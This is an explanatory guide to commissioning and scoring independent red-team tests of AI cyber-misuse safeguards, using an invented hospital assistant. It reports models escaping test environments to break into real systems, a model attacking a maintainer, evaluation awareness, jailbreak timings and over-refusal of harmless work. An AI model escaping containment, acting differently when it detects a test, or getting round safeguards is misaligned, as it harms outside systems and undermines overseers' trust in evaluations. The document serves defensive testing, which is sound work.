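The last check resembles a test that Anthropic has added before its own releases. It measures the model's behaviour, which can vary from run to run, so a few good results prove little. Even if the agent passes ten times in a row, its true failure rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A firewall rule should give the same result every time, so one careful test of it is more informative.

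The customer should check the network even if a supplier or outside tester provides the environment. Anthropic's models broke into real systems from environments that were supposed to have no internet access. The team should repeat the checks whenever it changes the model, the tools or the network. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. After the incident, it acknowledged that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

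## Specifying an independent test

A hospital can't easily find out for itself whether a vendor's filters would stop a skilled attacker, so it needs an outside tester. The tester and the vendor should agree in writing on what the test will measure before it starts. Otherwise the vendor can dismiss any successful bypass as unrealistic, and the tester can count even minor help from the AI as a failure.

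UK AISI published its main guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. It gives developers five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim. AISI recommends that outsiders collect some of the evidence or check the evidence the developer collects. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a short template for developers.

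More recent guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. Its July 2026 best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), addresses outside evaluators directly. AISI records that participants in the network's discussions left open such basic matters as what evaluators should disclose and how flexible a report template should be. A customer who commissions a test should therefore expect to write much of the specification.

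### The claim

Suppose a vendor advertises Tern, an invented assistant for hospital security teams, as "secure against misuse". No test could confirm that, since someone with enough time and skill will probably get through. AISI's method is to turn a rule from the usage policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. AISI also recommends stating which attackers the requirement covers and any assumptions behind it.

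For Tern, the claim might be that a professional penetration tester working for 40 hours can't get prohibited help on more than 5 of 60 requests. That is less impressive as an advertisement, but a tester could disprove it if it were false.

The hospital should also decide in advance which results would change its mind. If it would buy Tern whatever the score, it doesn't need to pay for the test. According to AISI, France's national institute for AI evaluation similarly advises evaluators with limited time and money to work out first which results matter for a decision.

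### The attacker

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical test in detail. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on a serious attempt. The testers must be more competent on average than these novices, have comparable resources and have a real incentive to succeed. If such testers fail, novices will probably fail too, whereas a test by novices would give little evidence about whether experts would fail.

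The assumption that attackers are novices is questionable for cybersecurity. Organised criminals can spend more than $30,000, and a novice can use a bypass that an expert has published. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having their testers keep working after release and watch social media and black markets for new techniques. A customer worried about organised crime should still assume a stronger attacker from the start.

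The choice of attacks matters as well as the choice of testers. In November 2026, UK AISI published a case study on how the choice of attack policy can make tests of monitors misleading. A specification should leave testers free to change their approach, because real attackers will change theirs.

Account bans should be tested separately from the filters. If the vendor keeps banning testers, they spend their time opening accounts instead of testing the filters. Clymer and colleagues propose that the vendor tell testers when it would have banned them, let them continue, and add a time penalty to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. For example, if a tester needs 30 hours to succeed and would have lost six accounts that each take five hours to replace, the attack would take 60 hours in practice, so the bans double the attacker's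 time.

### Prohibited and harmless requests

The prohibited requests should come from the use policy and cover the realistic ways an attacker might use the product. Clymer and colleagues have experts in the relevant threats compile them. Whoever compiles the list should label each request by category before testing begins, because a single total would hide differences in severity. Help with ransomware is a serious failure, but an answer to a request inside the safety margin may only be a nuisance to the vendor.

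A product that refuses everything would pass this part, so the tester also needs a set of harmless requests that must still work. AISI's summary of its five steps doesn't include one, so customers should ask for it. The best source is defenders' recent work, including borderline cases such as checking whether a patch has fixed a flaw. The tester should run both sets on the same configuration. If the vendor tightens a filter after a bypass, the tester must repeat the harmless requests.

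### The launch configuration

The launch configuration is the exact combination of model, filters and settings that customers receive. A record of it should include the version of each model and classifier, the thresholds, the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the account type, and which model answers after a request is blocked.

Developers often change these settings shortly before release. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, updated configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November, 11 days before the public launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A test that finished before such a change would not cover the version released to the public.

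Sometimes the final configuration isn't ready and the tester must use a stand-in. Clymer and colleagues accept this if the stand-in is conservative. If Tern passes with slightly weaker filters than customers will get, the result probably carries over to the final configuration, but a pass with stronger filters doesn't.

### Success, stopping and publication

A yes-or-no rule for success is simple, but it can't record partial help, which many answers give. Clymer and colleagues grade each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. The tester therefore needs the unprotected model's answers for comparison. The specification should set in advance the passing grade and the number of requests on which a technique must work to count as a universal jailbreak.

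Testers should normally continue after their first success. Clymer and colleagues plot the number of requests each tester gets answered against the hours spent, which shows whether the first bypass gave access to a narrow part of the product or most of it. Fixing the number of hours stops a vendor from ending the test while the score looks good. If three people find nothing in 40 hours each, they can report that result, but not that Tern has no bypass.

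The test result also needs an expiry date, since AISI warns that new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer can notice and correct a growing risk within a month, though they call that figure arbitrary.

The last item to specify is who may publish what. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents, such as an ordinary customer or a malicious expert. The institute also supports withholding sensitive cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and to keep the test questions out of future training data. The effort spent on the test, the rule for success and the scores can usually be public without helping an attacker.

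### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access", but doesn't define the term. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the UK defence institute RUSI, uses three levels of access from earlier research. With black-box access, the tester can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's workings and fuller documentation. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

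These levels mainly describe how much of the model's internals a tester can see. For a safeguard test, it may matter more whether the tester can see what the filters did and turn them off one at a time.

| Access | What the tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | Whether someone with that account can get prohibited help | Which safeguard worked or failed |
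| Documentation | Whether the vendor has a plausible defence against each threat | Whether the product matches the documents |
| Logs | Which layer acted on each request, and which model answered | What would have happened if that layer had missed it |
| Adjustable safeguards | How well each layer works alone, and whether layers miss the same requests | Whether customers receive the same settings |
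| Model internals | Whether checks on the model's internal signals work as the vendor describes | How the whole product performs in use |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what testers can learn when safeguards are adjustable. In one set of tests, SecureBio requested help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. Every version with production safeguards refused all of these requests, so a tester with a customer account would have reported a 100% refusal rate. But when OpenAI supplied an early version with the biology classifiers off, the model itself refused only 2.1%. Earlier pre-release models had refused 100% under the same conditions.

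The production classifiers had hidden the fact that the model itself almost never refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The model's own refusals matter because a jailbreak can defeat classifiers and trusted access can remove them. This was a biology test, but classifiers could hide the same weakness in a cyber test.

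### The security risks of giving testers access

Giving testers more access to a model also increases what could be stolen. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues use cases like this to explain why developers restrict access, and propose an Access-Risk Matrix to help developers and testers decide which precautions a test needs.

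The matrix draws on input from 39 experts, gathered mainly in three online workshops from October to December 2025. The participants included evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and staff from AI developers, and some of them reviewed drafts early in 2026. The matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. This selection covers the parts most relevant to a safeguard test.

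| Access | Model theft | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |

The purpose of a safeguard test is to find safety bypasses, so restricting the tester can't remove that risk. The vendor has to control what happens to the findings instead. The high rating for accidental exposure of results supports this, because a list of the requests that got through would be valuable to an attacker.

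The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and note that some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google supported the project, and AI developers have an interest in how dangerous outside access appears, though evaluators took part too. The study covers closed models and excludes access by government regulators. It is useful as a checklist, but a "high" rating alone is not sufficient reason for a vendor to refuse access.

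Most of the recommended precautions are ordinary security practice, such as hardware keys, session logs, accounts that expire automatically, and a checklist for closing access when the test ends. Contracts can require dangerous capabilities to be reported within a set number of hours and can protect good-faith researchers from legal claims. The burden of these measures is far smaller than the harm from a test that reaches the wrong conclusion because the tester could see too little.

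### What makes a tester independent

In a keynote quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outside firm doesn't necessarily fix this. Independence also depends on who pays the firm, who chooses the questions, who grades the answers and who can stop publication.

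A tester paid by the vendor may want to be hired again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. A fund would reduce any one company's influence, although the industry would still pay. For a single product, customers could share the cost. A fixed fee that is due whatever the result also helps.

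Whoever chooses the questions can make a test easy. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every request OpenAI had supplied, so OpenAI's choice of requests could hardly have made its safeguards look better. If the safeguards had done well on those requests, the result would have been less convincing because OpenAI had chosen them.

A tester who writes fresh questions must also keep them private, or the vendor could train the product to refuse those exact requests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. The vendor may see the questions in its logs once the test starts, so the contract should bar the vendor from training or tuning the product on them until the tester has finished.

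The graders should work for the tester and shouldn't know which configuration produced an answer. The vendor can point out factual mistakes, but the tester should make the final decision, including on what to publish. A vendor has good reasons to remove details that would help attackers and to ask for time to repair a flaw. But if it can also remove the score, the public will mostly see favourable results.

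Few arrangements are independent in every respect. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessment as a way to confirm developers' claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves developers much of the choice. SecureBio kept control of its methods but accepted OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance from the model. It also checked its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. UK AISI is a government body and doesn't depend on vendors' fees, but according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, it keeps details of its methods confidential and publishes only selected results, with limits on proprietary and security-related information.

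### Time, access and government testing

Independent testing is of little use if testers don't have enough time. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that developers were giving them days instead of weeks to study models before release. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, even if the developer isn't paying them.

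SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. That was enough time to find a serious weakness and check the repair, but it would have left little time for a second repair if the first had failed.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues for testing during training because a model can cause harm before its release. The breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's safety tests supports his argument. But early tests can't replace a test of the launch configuration, which may not exist until the final weeks before launch. A developer should let testers study the model early and then give them time to rerun the important tests on the finished product.

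Governments are in a better position to ask for access, but the US government relies largely on agreements with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has voluntary testing agreements with developers. When the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to any future model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic also promised to provide technical staff and computing power for this work. After a significant jailbreak, it will notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

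Access to the safeguards is the most useful of these promises, but Anthropic didn't commit to a minimum testing period, to publishing the findings, or to delaying a release if the government finds a problem. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the government's role in pre-release evaluation as still unsettled.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging, but the announcement doesn't give the hours CAISI spent, the requests it used or its success rate. A buyer can't tell from the phrase which attackers the safeguards would stop.

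### When a test differs from real use

Even a well-specified test can produce results that don't apply to the product, most simply because the settings differ. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which its models ran under different conditions. Different settings can also make a product look safer than it is, for example if the vendor applies stricter filters to accounts it knows belong to testers. A configuration problem also complicated AISI's work on GPT-5.5. Testers can reduce these risks by recording the settings at the start and end of the test, and by repeating a sample of requests from an ordinary customer account after launch.

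A harder problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is probably being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra already showed many. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high level of reasoning.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could distort the result in either direction. It might refuse more carefully because it expects someone to grade the answer, or it might help because it concludes that nothing in the exercise is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it attacked a software maintainer. A separate classifier that reads only the text should be much less affected, so the problem mainly affects tests of refusals and agent behavior.

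Suppose Tern refuses 96 of 100 prohibited requests. In 60 cases its written reasoning mentions that the request may be a test, and it refuses all 60. It refuses 36 of the other 40, or 90%. The 90% rate is probably a better guide to how Tern behaves in real use, but the two groups may also differ in difficulty, because the most blatant requests may both look like tests and be the easiest to refuse. The tester could rewrite the requests that looked like tests to resemble ordinary work and run them again.

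Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested gives only a minimum, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this. In September OpenAI updated that model's system card to caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also said readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. No specification can remove this uncertainty, but testers can report how often the model appeared to notice a test.

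### A specification for Tern

The numbers below are illustrative. A hospital with more to lose might assume a stronger attacker or require a lower failure rate.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | None of three testers, working separately, can get prohibited help on more than 5 of 60 requests within 40 hours |
| Decision | The hospital buys Tern only if this claim holds and Tern passes the harmless requests |
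| Attacker | A professional penetration tester with no inside knowledge of Tern, $5,000 for tools and two customer accounts |
| Account bans | The vendor reports each ban it would have imposed; the tester continues, with five hours added to the time used |
| Prohibited requests | The testing firm writes 60 from Tern's use policy; the vendor sees the categories beforehand but not the wording |
| Harmless requests | 100 recent tasks from hospital security teams, with patient data removed; Tern must complete at least 95 |
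| Launch configuration | Both parties record all versions, settings, tools and fallback models on the first and last days; after any change, the tester reruns both sets of requests |
| Access | Customer accounts for the main test, logs for every request, and a separate version with adjustable safeguards |
| Rule for success | Two graders each rate the answer at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 matches the model without safeguards; a third settles disagreements |
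| Universal jailbreak | One technique that succeeds on at least 45 of the 60 requests |
| Stopping point | 40 hours per tester, including ban penalties, even after a success; everyone stops at once if the test affects an outside system |
| Evaluation awareness | The tester reports results separately for cases in which the model's reasoning mentions a test |
| Payment and grading | A group of hospitals pays a fixed fee; the testing firm employs the graders and has the final say on scores |
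| Publication | The vendor gets 30 days to make repairs and may remove details that would help attackers, but not the scores; the tester states where it removed anything |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or its safeguards |

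## Running a red-team exercise

The specification for Tern, the invented hospital assistant, calls for three professional penetration testers. That is a sensible choice for a single test, but a vendor can also use an automated attacker, hold a public competition, or offer a bug bounty, which pays people who report valid bypasses.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
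| Expert team | High, because skilled people work for days | Deep on a few targets; testers can change approach as they learn | Low; another team may get a different result | Anything outside the team's experience |
| Automated attacker | High to build, low to rerun | Many attempts on a fixed list of tasks | High if nobody changes the attacker or its settings | Approaches the attacker can't invent; mistakes by an automated grader |
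| Public competition | Prizes, a platform and staff to check entries | Many people with different ideas, for a short time | Low, because the crowd changes | Attacks that need tools or time the rules don't allow |
| Bug bounty | Mostly payments for valid reports, plus staff to check them | Whatever participants choose to try | Very low | Silence, which may mean that nobody tried hard |

Anthropic tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the June 2026 launch using experts, an automated attacker and a bounty with a public competition. Most testers worked from the same set of attack tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than to a lack of skill in the model.

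The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. It had up to 400 turns to get a target model to complete a task, and it could rewind or restart when it was blocked. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against the ordinary Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. The same attacker faced all three models, so the comparison is fairer than one based on results from different human teams. But most of the tasks were simple, and Fable 5's classifiers had trained on attacks from Anthropic's own automated red-teamers, so they may have learned to recognise that style of attack in particular.

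The bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, had a public and a private part. By 5 June the public part had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that each worked on a single, simpler task. In the private part, participants made 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic then began paying private participants by the hour, partly to keep them interested in such a difficult target. In an ordinary bounty, which pays only for successes, people stop trying when they expect to earn nothing.

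Anthropic's launch announcement summarized the bounty only as "over 1,000 hours" without a universal jailbreak. Details in the system card make that result look less impressive. Public participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The totals also average about 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts were probably quick.

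Expert firms spent far less time and made more progress. Trajectory Labs found a way to make Opus 4.8, running with Fable's safeguards, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. The approach didn't work on every task. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. A third, ALICE, found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't complete any of the tasks.

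An hour from a casual participant is therefore worth much less than an hour from a specialist, and a vendor shouldn't add their hours together. For Tern, the hospitals would learn most from the experts at the start. An automated attacker would be more useful later, when the vendor changes the product every few weeks and nobody can afford to rehire the experts each time.

### How instructions shape the findings

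Testers tend to find the kinds of failure they were asked to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not define harm.

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether such differences matter. They took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. One AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five open-weight models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model graded the responses from 1 to 10, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that scored at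 least 6.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| Doesn't define the harm | 18.7% |

Instructions with examples produced about 50% more successes than those without. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may set off refusals. The kind of harm mattered nearly as much as the target model, with a typical change shifting the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 for harm and 1.31 for model. If two vendors test their products with different instructions, the difference in their scores may come from the instructions.

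The number of attacks makes the effect of examples look more certain than it is. Rewriting the five original documents didn't change whether they had examples, so the comparison rests on those five, which also differed in other ways. The same is true of definitions. The results held up when Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a more advanced model as attacker and as target, but none of the three kinds of harm was cybersecurity, and no humans took part. The results therefore don't justify expecting 50% more bypasses from adding examples to Tern's instructions.

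The list of test requests can also limit what testers look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or use such lists, and found that the practitioners' ideas about risk led them to overlook the context of a conversation, the type of interaction and who the user is. A list of 60 separate requests could easily miss help that an attacker gets piece by piece over a long session. Tern's testers should all get the same instructions for the scored requests, then spend some extra hours looking for anything else that worries them. The hospitals should report findings from those extra hours separately, and publish, or at least describe, the instructions.

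### From baseline to retest

The exercise should begin with a baseline in which the tester sends the prohibited and harmless requests in plain words, without trying to evade the safeguards, and records the answers. This shows how the safeguards respond to a careless attacker, and it can reveal a faulty setup before the time-consuming attempts at evasion begin.

A baseline should record what the model produced before each block, as well as the number of blocks. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of exploit-writing tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), but only after an average of 27 turns. The choice of prompts also affects the baseline. GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's policy less often than its predecessor on difficult cyber conversations from real use, but slightly more often on synthetic ones (97.5% compared with 97.3%). A vendor that published only the synthetic result could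 have reported an improvement.

Next the testers attack within a fixed budget of hours, attempts or computing cost, and they log failures as well as successes. Without this limit, a tester can keep going until something breaks and not report how long it took. Automated tests can sometimes adjust their effort as they go. In September 2026 AISI released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. Testers still have to set the stopping rule before the test starts.

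A second person should then confirm each bypass from the written record, using a new account and without help from the person who found it. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so one success may be a fluke. If the second person succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the report should give that figure. The second person needs to check that the answer would help an attacker, since an answer can sound confident and still contain code that doesn't work. With a product like Fable 5, they must also confirm which model replied.

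The testers send confirmed findings to the vendor privately, through an agreed channel. Some vendors also accept reports from the public, as Anthropic does for Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne. The vendor changes the safeguards and records the changes, and the testers try again.

In this retest, testers repeat the old attacks to see whether the repair worked, and use a fresh budget for new attacks to see whether the product has become harder to bypass in general. Ideally, someone new should join the second round, because the original testers may keep returning to the ideas that worked before.

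Finally, the tester repeats the harmless requests. A general set of harmless requests isn't enough. In a test across 16 policy areas, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts, yet its classifiers triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic's list of benign security work, which also covers debugging and disaster planning, is a better starting point. If Tern completes 97 of its 100 harmless tasks before a repair and 93 afterwards, it now fails the hospitals' requirement of 95, even if the repair stopped every known bypass.

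A repair can look better than it is if testers don't check whether it also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic's July repair to Fable 5, for example, nearly always stopped the reported bypass but also blocked ordinary coding more often.

### The GPT-5.5 case

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went through most of this cycle before its release in April 2026, but the most important retest failed for a mundane reason. OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests and access to the model with its safeguards in place. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every request in the set, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

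OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards and gave AISI a new version to test. That version had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify whether the final safeguards were effective. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card it published on 23 April.

OpenAI had also commissioned separate campaigns in which outside experts tried to get the most serious kinds of cyber help, including over long agent tasks. The campaigns helped OpenAI compare successive versions and confirmed that later ones better resisted the attacks seen earlier. The final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from the campaigns.

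That result doesn't fill the gap left by AISI, whose jailbreak came from a different test. It covers only jailbreaks that the campaigns found, that somebody verified and that OpenAI rated as high severity. OpenAI's account also doesn't give the number of testers, the hours they spent or the number of verified jailbreaks, so "all" could refer to a few jailbreaks or hundreds.

The updates may well have stopped AISI's jailbreak, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result. But a buyer in April could conclude from the system card only that experts had defeated an earlier version in less than a working day, and that AISI hadn't been able to check the fix. OpenAI could have settled the question by giving AISI a corrected version before launch, even if that meant a short delay.

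A brief check at the start of a retest can catch configuration problems. The vendor and tester run a few requests with known results, confirm that the expected filters respond, and compare the settings with the launch configuration. If something is wrong, they have lost only an hour and can still reschedule the experts.

### Why blocking old attacks says little about new ones

Once a vendor has seen an attack, it can train a classifier on that attack and many variations of it. A perfect score on a retest is then weak evidence that the system will stop real attackers, who can look for attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

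Two tests of Fable 5's launch safeguards gave very different results. An unnamed partner of Anthropic sent harmful cyber requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. AISI's red-teamers tested the same version of the safeguards and, within a few hours, developed their own jailbreak that got answers to single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A buyer who saw only the partner's result would have overestimated the protection.

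Old attacks are worth retesting because an update can reopen a hole the vendor closed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Doing both is better than repeating old attacks alone, although attackers built by one company may miss the same weaknesses as its defences.

A tester can roughly estimate how many bypasses remain by using two teams that don't communicate. Suppose one team finds ten ways past Tern's filters and another finds eight, with two in common. The first team found a quarter of the second team's bypasses, so it may have found about a quarter of all bypasses, which suggests a total of about 40. Together the teams found 16. If the vendor fixes only those, a retest will show them all blocked while about 24 others remain open.

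Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that every bypass is equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A good repair may also close several related bypasses at once. The figure of 24 is therefore very uncertain, but it is more useful than assuming that none remain.

### What hours to first bypass can measure

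The time experts need to find a bypass is a useful measure because attackers need that time too, and a slower attack gives the vendor longer to notice and stop it. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, though it doesn't expect to prevent every one. It expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

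AISI's early data showed large improvements by this measure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI (2025) reported that the team needed about 10 minutes to break the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

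AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the 40-fold figure applied only to biological misuse, which the government's announcement didn't mention. Protection against other kinds of harm was much weaker. Davies gave the example of a model that took about five hours to break for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Protection also varied by provider. Some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. AISI eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A security team in 2025 could not have assumed that its assistant was 40 times harder to misuse for hacking.

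In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on a capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack, so greater capability alone did not make models much safer. Davies attributed most of the improvement to developers' targeted investment in defences such as separate classifiers. The AI news site Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's similar conclusion that differences usually reflect "how much company effort and resource" went into the defences. It is therefore reasonable to ask a vendor how much of that effort went into preventing cyber misuse.

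Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". AISI's team broke the older model in 10 minutes by using a public attack it already knew, and a team that didn't know the attack might have needed days. AISI's attackers have also become more sophisticated as defences improved, so seven hours of their work in 2026 may indicate a stronger safeguard than seven hours in 2024.

Luck also affects how long it takes to find a bypass. Suppose a team has the same chance of finding one in every hour it works. If it succeeds once, after six hours, the true average time could be from about 1.6 to 237 hours, at 95% confidence. Under the same assumption, two equally strong products would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. AISI's 40-fold difference probably reflects a real improvement, because the developers had added defences designed for biological misuse. But the difference between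 six hours and nine is too small to justify choosing one product over another.

Comparing the hours testers need to bypass two products' safeguards is most informative when the same people attack both products with the same tools, requests and definition of success. The report should describe the testers' experience and what they knew about the products beforehand. It should also say what each bypass achieved, because getting a short answer to one question takes much less work than getting an agent to carry out a complete attack.

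### Results for the newest models

AISI's red-teamers partially bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got answers to single requests in a few hours, then spent about two more days extending the jailbreak to agent tasks. It sometimes allowed several steps of malicious work, but they couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task. When Anthropic released the model, the red-teamers were still testing and thought a modified attack might succeed.

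AISI warned against comparing this with results such as the six hours it needed for GPT-5.5, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods substantially to long agent tasks. Some of those two days therefore went into building the test. AISI's results do suggest that Fable 5's protection was much stronger for long tasks than for single questions. Anthropic designed it that way, weighting the classifiers' training towards long agent tasks because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

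Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the highest level on its own draft scale, for Fable 5.1, which was released in September. This is more reassuring the harder people looked for one. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 is just as robust even though it blocks less. The most convincing support for that claim would be a test in which the same attackers spent the same number of hours on both versions.

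Buyers also need to test each new version of a model, because a newer version from the same company may not be harder to bypass. On difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, across many kinds of harm, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, though not in biology. But GPT-6.2 Astra, which came two months later, was less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI had to adjust the model's refusals before launch.

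AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra come from a capability test with the cyber safeguards off, so they don't show how well those safeguards work. AISI's safeguard findings often appear in developers' own publications, as those on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 did in system cards. Between January and October 2026, AISI's blog listed many capability tests, but no post title announced a safeguard test of a particular commercial model. Anthropic printed AISI's statement in full, including the warning about comparisons, while OpenAI summarised the result in its own words. Buyers considering Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra should ask the developer for the outside tester's own statement about that exact version, including the hours spent and the tasks attempted.

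## Scoring the results

A red-team exercise produces a long log of requests and answers, which the tester has to reduce to a few numbers. The usual ones are the attack success rate, universality, the effort or money needed for a first bypass, and the false positive rate. Any of them can make a weak product look strong if the vendor reports it without the others.

Suppose testers try ten techniques on each of the 60 prohibited requests for Tern, the invented hospital assistant. They get prohibited help in 30 of the 600 attempts, so the attack success rate is 5%. That rate could come from ten techniques that each work on three requests, or from one that works on 30. The single technique is more serious, because anyone who learns it can get help with half of the prohibited requests.

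The rate also depends on whether the tester counts attempts or attackers. Gray Swan, which helped run Anthropic's Fable 5 bounty, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker includes competition results in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded, but 1,179 people (26%) got past a model's safeguards at least once. Participants could choose from 26 models, so the 26% is not the risk for any one product. Still, a vendor could truthfully quote the 2.8% to a customer who cares about how many attackers succeed.

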